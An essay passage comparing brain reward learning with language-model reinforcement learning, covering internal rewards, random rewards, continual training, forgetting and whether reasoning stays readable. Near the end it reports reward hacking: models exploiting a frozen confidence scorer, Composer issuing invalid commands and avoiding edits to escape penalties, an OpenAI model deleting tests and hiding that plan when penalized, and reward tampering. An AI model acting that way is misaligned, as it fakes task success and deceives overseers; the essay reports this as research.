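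Songbirds provide clearer evidence of a reward that the brain computes from memory. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to or strays further from the memorized song. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone uses this example to support a broader theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

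Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution largely fixed the second, which supplies many different rewards, including some for play and exploration. However, fixed circuits can't contain a concept such as "a scientist I admire", yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of one. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors make the connection. Laughter is one of his examples:

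1. An innate circuit makes a baby laugh when there is a slight sign of danger, such as tickling, but the baby is otherwise safe.
2. An assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict this reaction. Connections that help with the prediction survive, and the others weaken.
3. Years later, a joke activates some of the same neurons. The assessor predicts the reaction, and the steering subsystem can then respond to a thought.

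One assessor would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, much as a critic does. Only parts of this account have direct evidence:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The steering regions are unusually complex | Measured in mice: they contain a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types |
| Innate circuits create social needs | Measured in mice: particular neurons in the hypothalamus help to produce loneliness |
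| Dopamine carries several teaching signals | Partly measured: flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which project to different parts of a learning centre |
| Reward can depend on a comparison with a memory | Measured in songbirds |
| Assessors connect learned concepts to innate reactions | Conjecture |
| There are hundreds or thousands of assessors, mostly in and around the striatum | Conjecture |

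The measurements fit the theory, but they could have other explanations. The hypothalamus and brainstem may contain such varied cells because they also control breathing, hormones and reflexes. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that rats' dopamine neurons respond when an expected reward changes flavour but not value. This is further evidence that the neurons signal more than reward, although a flavour is still something in the outside world. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory is incomplete and that testing it might require large new brain-mapping projects.

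### Confidence as a reward

Researchers have also tried to train language models without an answer key. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the verifier with the model's own confidence. Their method, Intuitor, scores a response by

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σ log(V × p)

where n is the number of tokens in the response and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The sum runs over every position and every possible token, and p is that token's probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50/50 split scores 0 and a 90/10 split scores 0.51. GRPO then treats the scores like any other reward.

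The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, which trained only on mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting what programs output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Confidence | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

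Rewarding the model's confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming. Part of the benefit probably comes from learning to respond coherently. A smaller model, which at first wrote repetitive nonsense when given chat prompts, improved from 9% to 53% on the mathematics test.

A model can also learn to exploit a confidence score. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the base model as the scorer, the trained model learned to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scorer changed along with the model.

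### When five of eight answers agree and are wrong

The reward can also come from agreement among the model's own answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each question, took the most common answer as the label, and gave a reward of 1 to every response that matched it. They trained on the test questions, without the correct answers. On a 2024 mathematics exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%.

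Suppose that the correct answer to a question is 12, but five of eight responses say 14. GRPO then produces these advantages:

| Answer | Responses | Advantage with the correct label | Advantage with the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| 14 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| 15 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The vote reinforces the error and suppresses the correct answer, so the next group will probably contain even more 14s. In an idealized version of the training, each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, three rounds raise the odds of 14 from 5 to 3 to 40 to 3, and its probability from 63% to 93%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this probability approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at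 a time, with a confidence reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases.

Zuo and colleagues point out that when the vote picks a wrong answer, responses with other wrong answers still correctly get a reward of 0. On the 2024 exam, the vote was initially right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right because the model's mistakes were so scattered. The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. If two of eight responses agree on a wrong answer and the other six are wrong in different ways, six of the eight rewards are right. But the vote still makes the repeated mistake more likely, whereas a real verifier would give every response 0 and leave the model unchanged.

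### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

After training, the average single response from Zuo and colleagues' models was more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 64 responses. This would not be possible if training affected each question separately, because a model could then at best learn to give its original majority answer every time.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the weights that all questions share. In a large batch, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that question. The rest comes from the other questions, so a wrong label does little damage unless many wrong labels push in the same direction. Suppose 400 questions each push the weights one unit in a useful direction, and 100 wrong labels each add an error of three units. The errors add up to only about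 3 × √100 = 30 units if their directions are unrelated, but to 300 if they all point the same way.

The researchers tested this by corrupting correct labels. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the expected update pointing in the right direction. But when they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, the expected update had a cosine of only 0.29 with the correct one (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Errors from majority votes affected the update like random errors.

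They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems that weren't in the training data. After training, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This is good evidence that a model can correct some mistakes without being told about them. But training on correct labels still worked better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

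### Why the gains end

In longer runs, training on internal rewards tends to fail. He et al. compared five such rewards on about 17,000 problems. At first, majority voting kept up with training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the model's reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy fell after about 1,000 steps. The failures differed between rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

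Surprisingly, with the number of steps fixed at 600, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but failed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved scores on other tests even when the problems were chosen because the model's majority answer before training was nearly always wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, suggests why. A model that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself and gets the maximum reward. A slight general bias towards 7 gains strength from every problem in training, whereas the weights specific to one problem learn only when that problem comes up. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and the general bias has more time to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins at about

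N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial bias, λ is how strongly the problems share it, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving λ makes the safe number of problems about four times as large. In a small transformer, removing the shared bias prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. However, predictions based on the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse.

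This account is compatible with the finding that wrong votes cancel. Wilson and colleagues studied short runs, and even in those, the errors from successive steps tended slightly to point the same way. This may be harmless over 20 steps but cause serious problems over 1,000.

### Random rewards

The strangest results come from rewards that carry no information at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on a newer exam. It describes three competing explanations:

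- PPO-style clipping may favour habits the model already has. It soon stops an unlikely token from rising, but with ε at 0.2 a token at 0.9 would have to pass 1.08 before clipping took effect, which is impossible. Critics argue that this effect is too small.
- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.
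- Stronger models may lose less from random rewards, because fewer of the responses that get rewarded by chance are wrong.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that much of Qwen's apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format. The trained model was about as accurate as the untrained model was without the chat template.

Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its text training and trained each one further with correct or random rewards.

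| Version of OLMo-2 | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in text training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of general text training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly after a switch to more specialized text | large | 26.8 points |

Four of the eight runs produced nearly all of the last average gain of 26.8 points, so any single run was a gamble. That gain came from the first of twelve versions saved during the specialized stage. Across all twelve, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Keeping only the successful runs would require an answer key to identify them.

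In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got past 23%. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

### Can an internal signal teach something new?

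An internal signal can teach a skill that the learner has but uses unreliably, or one where checking an answer is easier than finding it. He and colleagues tried this with a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, using the model's judgments of its own solutions as the reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own lenient judging, but its judgments recovered and it kept improving. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The young songbird is in a similar position, because it can tell how its song should sound long before it can sing it.

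In both cases, the knowledge needed for checking originally came from elsewhere, since the bird learned the song from a tutor and the model learned arithmetic from text. In Byrnes's theory, evolution supplies the standard, and an assessor that stops predicting innate reactions loses its connections, but majority voting has no such correction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish bad luck in a small sample from a model's real preference for a wrong answer. More samples can fix bad luck, but a real preference generally can't be detected without outside information. One remedy, in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to check the most popular answer with tools before rewarding it.

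A person with a confident misconception probably has the same difficulty. No innate circuit reacts to an error in algebra, so the sense that a proof is right has to come from experience, including times when a teacher or a failed calculation showed that a similar feeling was wrong.

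## What changes when learning stops before use?

Reward keeps changing the brain throughout life. In *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Are Intertwined*, Yoo and Collins give the example of choosing clothes in the morning. Someone who relies on the view from the window and ends up badly dressed for the day will be more likely to keep the weather app's forecast in mind next time. Language models usually stop learning in this way before anyone uses them. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes them as largely static once deployed. If a released model makes the same mistake in a thousand conversations, its weights don't change.

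### When the rule reverses

The difference matters most when something that used to be right becomes wrong. Lloyd, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to use working memory*, trained six rats in a maze that first guided them left or right, then led them along an arm to a junction where they had to choose a direction. At first, a rat got a reward for repeating the guided turn. Once it could do this reliably, the researchers reversed the rule and rewarded only the opposite turn. The rats had needed 17 to 25 sessions of about 36 trials each to learn the first rule, and all of them learned the second one faster.

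The researchers compared the rats with two simulated learners, each with a single memory slot. Like Todd and colleagues' model, both learned from reward what to store and how to act. One was an actor-critic, and the other used SARSA, an algorithm that learns a separate value for every choice in every situation. Both learned the first rule at about the same rate as the rats, but only the SARSA learner learned faster after the reversal.

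The SARSA learner was faster because it changed which way it turned while leaving its memory decisions mostly unchanged. In the version that best fitted the rats, the learning rate was 0.31 and eligibility traces shrank to 3% of their size with each step. Suppose the learner fully expects a reward of 1, turns the old way and gets nothing. The value of that turn drops from 1 to 0.69, but the value of a memory decision one step earlier drops by only about 0.01. Later trials would carry the error further back, but by then the learner has started to turn the other way. Storing the guided turn is still useful because both rules depend on it. When Lloyd and colleagues stopped the traces from fading, the SARSA learner lost its advantage.

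The rats may therefore have learned quickly because they didn't have to retrain their gates. The experiment didn't test a rule that depended on something new, such as the colour of a light, which would have required different gating. The researchers observed only the rats' choices, and the gates are part of the simulation.

Neither simulated learner can store two rules at once, so each reversal overwrites what it learned before. Real animals do better. Lloyd and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats switched after a single trial once they had been through many reversals.

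The striatum may keep old rules after an animal learns new ones. In *Corticostriatal Plasticity Established by Initial Learning Persists after Behavioral Reversal*, Ghosh and Zador (2021) trained mice to go one way for low sounds and the other way for high ones. Learning left a pattern in the strength of the connections from the auditory cortex to the striatum, and the researchers could tell from a single brain slice which rule a mouse had learned. Other mice learned one rule and then its reverse, which took them about as long as the first. In 12 of these 14 mice, the pattern still matched the first rule, so the new behaviour must have depended on changes elsewhere. The connections studied were in the tail of the striatum, where Greenstreet and colleagues found that dopamine barely responds to reward, so the connections that gate working memory may behave differently.

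### Adapting within a context

A model with fixed weights can adapt to a reversed rule only through its context. If a user writes "from now on, go the other way", attention can draw on that sentence for every later answer. This takes one sentence instead of hundreds of trials, but the model returns to the old rule in a new conversation without that sentence.

Working out the new rule from feedback alone is harder for a model. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the participant hears only whether each choice was correct, and the sorting rule changes several times. All the language models did substantially worse than people. Their accuracy didn't improve with more turns under the same rule, and it fell as the conversation grew longer. These were early 2025 models at the latest, and the result doesn't reflect a general limit of fixed weights. In a 2025 paper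 cited in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), Hao, Alexandre and Yu reported human-level flexibility on the same kind of task for models that also process images.

### Does the prefrontal cortex learn the same way?

Part of the brain may also learn quickly without changing its connections, as Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) propose in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. In their account, dopamine slowly adjusts the synapses of a network made up of the prefrontal cortex and connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus. Over many related tasks, these adjustments produce a network that can learn a new task through its activity. This is called meta-reinforcement learning because one learning process creates another.

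They simulated it with a recurrent network, in which activity from one step feeds into the next. At each step, the network received the current observation, its last action and its last reward. They trained it on a long series of problems, each with two options that gave rewards with different probabilities, then froze the weights and gave it new problems. The network tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. It settled faster when the training problems had always paired a good option with a bad one.

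The network could also handle reversals. In an experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets gave juice at a time, and sometimes the targets swapped. After a monkey discovered the swap at one target, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other target, before the monkey had tried it again. A rule that updates only the target just tried can't explain this. The simulated network produced the same pattern with frozen weights, because its activity represented which target was currently rewarded.

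Another simulation was based on Harry Harlow's experiments, in which monkeys chose between two new objects for six trials, then got another pair. With enough practice, they needed only one trial to learn which object hid the food. The network learned to do this too, but only 14 of 50 copies reached top performance. Wang and Kurth-Nelson were looking for broad similarities to the animal results, not a precise fit. The effect requires only recurrent connections, so it doesn't show that the striatum works as a gate.

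On this view, a language model with fixed weights resembles the prefrontal network within a single task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) likewise connects this kind of fast learning to working memory. The resemblance is real but incomplete:

| | Brain, according to Wang and Kurth-Nelson | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Dopamine changes synapses over many tasks | Text training and reward training change the weights |
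| Fast learning | Activity in the prefrontal network | Computation over the context |
| Slow learning during use | Continues | Usually stops at release |
| Does the fast learner receive the reward as an input? | Yes | Only if someone puts it in the context |

GRPO uses the score only to update the weights and never puts it in the model's context. Training on single questions therefore gives a model no direct practice at adjusting to rewards as they arrive. Training agents over many turns can provide some, because error messages and test results appear in the context.

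*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory in mice. The mice chose between two water spouts, and the better side switched every 60 to 80 trials. In five mice, the researchers used light to block an enzyme in the orbitofrontal cortex that synapses need in order to strengthen. Over 30 sessions, these mice learned to follow recent rewards more slowly than five control mice. In five other mice that had already mastered the task, the same treatment made no detectable difference. Silencing the area in trained mice, however, largely removed the influence of past rewards on their next choice.

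The experiment by Hattori and colleagues is good evidence that synaptic change in one frontal area sets up a faster kind of learning that depends on neural activity. It doesn't show that trained mice learn through activity alone, because the experiment blocked only one type of synaptic change there, and synapses in the striatum could still change after every choice.

### Comparing models with people learning new games

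In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with people on games that both had to learn. Thirty-two people played simple video games in a brain scanner. The objects were plain coloured squares, so the players had to discover what each one did. Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families played text versions of the same games. The models' weights stayed fixed, but they could read all their earlier moves and reasoning.

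The researchers counted how many steps each player needed to win a level for the first time, then measured how far each model's distribution was from the human one, with zero being a perfect match. The reasoning models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. Two conventional reinforcement learning agents, which had to learn each game by changing their weights, scored 3.07 and 3.22 because they needed far more experience. However, this measure does not cover levels that a model never won. People solved 75% of levels, while the models solved between 11% and 65%.

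The models also had trouble improving on a success. After a first win, people typically needed 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models needed 45 to 88. Some models repeated their winning route exactly, even when their reasoning had described a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

To compare the models with the brain, the researchers showed seven of them what the human players had seen and used the models' activations to predict the players' brain scans. These predictions were about ten times as accurate as those from the conventional agents, in both the striatum and the cortex. In visual areas, the best models reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the signal, but scans are noisy and the researchers couldn't estimate the highest possible score.

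This match provides little evidence about learning. The program started afresh at every moment of the game and recorded the activations before the model had written anything. Removing 90% of the game's history hardly affected the predictions. Botos and colleagues conclude that the models and the brain represent the current state of the game in similar ways, not that they learn or plan alike. The behavioural results support the idea that people learn such games more like a model reading its context than like an agent trained from scratch. But people and language models both start with extensive general knowledge, which could explain much of the similarity.

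### Models that keep training

Some companies do update a model's weights while people are using it. Cursor, which makes programming tools, did this with Tab, a model that suggests code. Releasing a new version and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The company later extended the method to Composer, a model that edits code as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which they collect billions of tokens from real use, turn users' reactions into rewards, update all the weights and test the result before releasing it. The company reports modest gains from its own comparison on live users, with 2.28% more of the model's edits staying in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

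Composer also learned new ways to exploit its reward as training continued. The program at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue an invalid command on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team fixed both problems by changing the reward calculation.

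Composer is closer to a brain than a fixed model is, but all its users share the same weights, so a programmer who corrects it changes everyone's model very slightly and doesn't get a personal version. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions for particular organizations.

Research systems use similar cycles. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), a program extracts lessons from a model's recent experience and trains them into its weights before the next round of use. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model improved after each of two rounds of feedback from simulated users. Two rounds are too few to show what happens over months.

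### What a model forgets

New training can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitating examples did, in both Llama and Qwen models, and taught the new task at least as well. *RL's Razor* reports the same advantage when both methods reach equal performance on the new task.

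Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text, which the model writes itself in reinforcement learning. Suppose the model gives a token in an example a probability of 0.01. Imitation raises that token's score with a gradient of 0.99 every time the example comes up. In reinforcement learning, the model would write the token only about once in 100 attempts, so most updates adjust things it already does. Reward itself may not protect old abilities, since in *RL's Razor*, training on an ideal set of answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

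The usual comparisons may also exaggerate how much imitation harms a model. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that imitation causes far less forgetting when researchers choose its settings to preserve old abilities. Pushing for the last gains on a new task could cause severe forgetting, even with a method that trains on the model's own text.

Companies can detect such losses only in the abilities they test. Jackson and colleagues run each new version of Composer on a set of coding tests and release it if there are no significant regressions, but they give no figures for what it forgets. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) applies a stricter test by training a model on 20 facts, one after another, and checking whether it can still use all the earlier ones without seeing them in the prompt.

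### Notes as a substitute for learning

Developers can avoid this kind of forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged and storing lessons as text that a program adds back to the context when it seems relevant. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents with frozen weights that learn from feedback during use. The benefits were uneven. On some tasks, Mistral Large went from zero successes in four attempts to three when given a memory store, but on many others the model still failed every time.

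Stored notes can carry a reversed rule into the next conversation, and a user can read or delete them. But the program has to find the right note, and the model has to follow it. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of detail, a note can prompt it to check, but the tendency returns whenever the note is missing.

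## Which predictions from the brain hold for language models?

The gating theory is useful for understanding language models only if it leads to predictions that people wouldn't have made without it. If a result is equally likely whether or not the striatum gates thoughts, finding it in a language model gives no reason to take the comparison more seriously. At least four predictions are definite enough to test:

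| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reward strengthens steps that merely accompany success along with those that cause it | Reward training reliably removes reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on |
| A learned policy for controlling memory or reasoning carries over to new tasks with the same structure | Gains stay within the training tasks, or spread regardless of structure |
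| Reasoning that never gets a score of its own drifts away from readable language | It stays readable after long reward training |
| Reward builds habits of thought and need not create a desire for reward | Trained models regularly give up the task to get the reward |

### Steps that merely accompany success

In PBWM, dopamine changes every synapse that has just taken part in a gating decision, so a reward also strengthens gates that stored something useless. GRPO should have a similar effect, because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. This could produce vestigial reasoning, which is text that accompanied reward during training but doesn't help the model reach its answer.

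If a useless step is unrelated to success, training on average makes it neither more nor less common. If the step tends to occur in successful responses, training makes it more common. An experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues illustrates how this can happen. They trained a model to approve or deny loan applications by a hidden rule, which in one version was to approve applicants with a negative net income. A model that mentions income will probably apply common sense and approve the wrong applicants.

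Suppose the model mentions income in 40% of its responses and gets 20% of those right, but gets 50% right when it discusses something else. Its overall success rate is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. The average push on mentioning income is 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.38) = −0.072, and the push on discussing something else is +0.072. The model therefore learns to write about something like employment history, which has nothing to do with the rule. Meanwhile, the network can learn the rule without writing it down.

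Arditi later made a trained model answer without any reasoning, and its accuracy fell only slightly. So the model had hardly needed the text it kept writing. The test was informal, and the task was simple enough to solve in a single pass through the network.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked at a much wider range of tasks. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), depends on how early the model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens and force the model to answer. If p(k) is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p(T) is the probability after all T tokens,

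CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for the largest possible difference. Suppose the probability is 0.2 throughout the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 throughout the second. JS is then 0.40 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is 0.20. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0.

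Their second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning. A program deletes the answer from the text, and GPT-4o mini then tries to recover it twice, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two attempts agree.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out their reasoning were about 5 points less accurate on average than the models that answered directly. Where either measure ended higher, the reasoning models were about 18 points more accurate.

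By contrast, training on the hardest level of the MATH test raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Reward can therefore make reasoning matter more when the model needs it to solve the problem.

Two changes to training improved the reasoning on tasks where reward training alone did not. On eight tasks with almost no useful reasoning, training the model to imitate 64 worked examples before reward training raised final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and SR from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved the reasoning, without changing accuracy much. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such copies.

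These results show that rewarding answers doesn't guarantee useful reasoning. They don't show that it strengthens useless reasoning, which was the prediction. In some tasks the reasoning text shrank to almost nothing. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt. SR may also understate how checkable reasoning is, since a real reader usually has the question.

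Any learner that applies one score to many steps will sometimes credit the wrong ones, and comparing many attempts will correct part of the error, so the prediction isn't specific to the striatum. A version specific to the brain would add that useless steps are reinforced most when they come shortly before dopamine release, because synaptic eligibility fades within seconds. That addition doesn't hold for GRPO, which gives a useless token the same advantage wherever it appears in the response.

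### Policies that carry over to new tasks

According to the gating theory, people learn when to let items into and out of memory separately from how to respond to each item. The memory policy could then carry over to a task with different items and buttons.

Bhandari and Badre (2018) tested this in *Learning and transfer of working memory gating policies*, using a task like the one in Chatham and colleagues' scanning study. People used a number to determine whether a letter or a symbol mattered. The number came either first, so they could store only the relevant item, or last, so they had to select that item from memory.

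People who had practised one order carried its gating policy over to new contexts. This transfer depended on the order of events in the task, not on shared links between items and responses. *Examining the Trainability and Transferability of Working-Memory Gating Policies* (Sabah, Meiran and Dreisbach, 2021) reports that people also carried a policy over when the number moved to the other end of the sequence. A learned policy can therefore persist where it may no longer be the best one.

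Sabah and colleagues then tested for wider transfer in 80 students. As predicted, the half who practised with the number first improved more at switching between two ways of classifying pictures than the half who practised with it last. But the number-first group started out slower, so they had more room to improve. On another test, in which an X counted as a target only after an A, the two groups did equally well, contrary to the prediction.

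Most tests of transfer in language models change the subject of the problems rather than their structure. In Karan and Du's comparison, a Qwen model trained with GRPO only on mathematics also improved at programming and graduate-level science. But the base model achieved most of the same improvement when sampled at a low temperature. Less random sampling could therefore explain all but 2.5 points of the gain in programming and 4.6 points of the gain in science.

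In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, rewarding a smaller Qwen model for correct answers in mathematics raised its score at predicting the output of programs by about 10 points, while its score at writing programs fell slightly. Predicting an output means carrying out steps in order, as in arithmetic, so the result looks like transfer between tasks with a similar structure. But the researchers didn't design the comparison to test that, and the two programming tests differ in many other ways.

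The agents that rewrite their own memory come closer to Bhandari and Badre's experiment. MemAgent and MEM1 applied a learned memory policy to much longer versions of the tasks they had trained on. A better test would train one agent with the question before the document and another with the question after it, then swap the order and change the topic of the documents. If the agents behaved like people, the one trained with the question last would at first store too much when the question came first.

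Any learner that uses the same weights for many tasks should show some transfer. The more specific claim, that a memory policy can carry over while responses change, requires separately learned memory actions, though not necessarily a striatum. Even these may not be enough, since the actor-critic in Lloyd and colleagues' simulations of rats had a learned gate but learned a reversed rule faster only after the researchers modified it. A matched test in language models could therefore give the analogy some specific support, but the existing tests can't.

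### Does unscored reasoning stay readable?

The contents of a stripe have to be useful to the rest of the brain, but nobody else has to understand them. Steve Byrnes gives the example of a teenager who takes up number theory and becomes a mathematician. Years later, her notes would make no sense to her younger self, even those written in words. If reward training changed a language model as much as those years changed her, and rewarded only its answers, its reasoning should become similarly hard to follow.

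This hasn't happened so far. Reasoning models write some strange passages, but most of their reasoning is still readable. Byrnes contrasts it with an opaque chain of thought, which might look like a string of seemingly random tokens from several languages. Rewarding the answer does nothing to keep the text readable, so Byrnes infers that imitating human text still shapes these models far more than reward does.

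Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, reasons in the other direction. Because models get most of their abilities from imitation, he expects their reasoning to stay readable for some time. Each argument starts from the other's conclusion, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Byrnes's inference also has a weakness, because a policy gradient can reinforce only what a model writes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million responses during training (10,400 steps of 512 each). If a private shorthand had a one in 100 million chance of appearing in any response, it would probably never have appeared. The text could then stay readable even if reward had changed the model greatly in other ways. But a shorthand could still develop gradually, through changes that are each likely enough to occur.

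Critics of the inference also point out that readable text can be compressed or incomplete, or use familiar words in new senses. Readability therefore doesn't show how much reward has changed the computation between tokens. Byrnes accepts this and claims only that reward can't have *totally* transformed models whose reasoning people can still mostly follow. That seems right, but the changes could still be large.

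Yu and colleagues found examples of such incomplete text. When they trained a model to transform grids of numbers, it became more accurate, but its reasoning often shrank to a general plan. The English was still clear, but without the intermediate grids a reader could no longer check the work.

The language of the chains of thought also shows small signs of drift. R1-Zero mixes English and Chinese. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model considering how to "maximize final reward" inserts the phrase "makes illusions" in brackets for no obvious reason. Isolated examples like this can't show how common the drift is.

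Developers could reward readable reasoning directly, but scoring the reasoning can make it misleading. In another OpenAI experiment, a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When it was rewarded only for the result, it stated this plan briefly and openly. When it was also penalized for mentioning the trick, it wrote a long, apparently sincere attempt at the problem and barely hinted at its plan before deleting the tests.

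Any system rewarded only for results would be expected to drift, so this prediction gives gating no special support. The brain is also an awkward model for drift, since the firing patterns in a stripe were never readable, whereas a chain of thought starts out as ordinary language because the base model learned from text.

### Habits of thought or a desire for reward?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained system will not usually seek reward for its own sake. In a policy gradient, reward is a number that determines how the weights change. It strengthens the computations that led to it, whatever they were about. Turner's example is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward would strengthen a thought about activating reward circuits only if the person had had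 that thought.

The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts away trash. The reward strengthens the robot's tendency to notice and pick up trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, that knowledge alone doesn't motivate it to press the button.

Turner supports the argument by noting that the brain learns from reward, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their reward circuits. Many avoid addictive drugs because addiction would damage things they care about more. But Turner also accepts that some people strongly value reward itself and that many value it a little. The comparison therefore shows only that a desire for reward isn't inevitable.

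Models often cheat in training, for instance by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner doesn't count this as seeking reward, because a model can learn a trick that scores well without the score becoming its goal. By Turner's stricter standard, a reward-seeker reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't get both. To settle a public prediction, Turner also requires that the model try to influence the reward signal itself.

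One Anthropic experiment supports Turner's view. Researchers trained Claude on tasks that encouraged increasingly serious cheating, then gave it a chance to change its own reward function, which it did in only a tiny share of about 33,000 trials. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four training games, one of which involved tampering with the reward. This is a serious safety problem, but it doesn't refute Turner, whose argument also implies that tampering can become a habit once it has earned reward.

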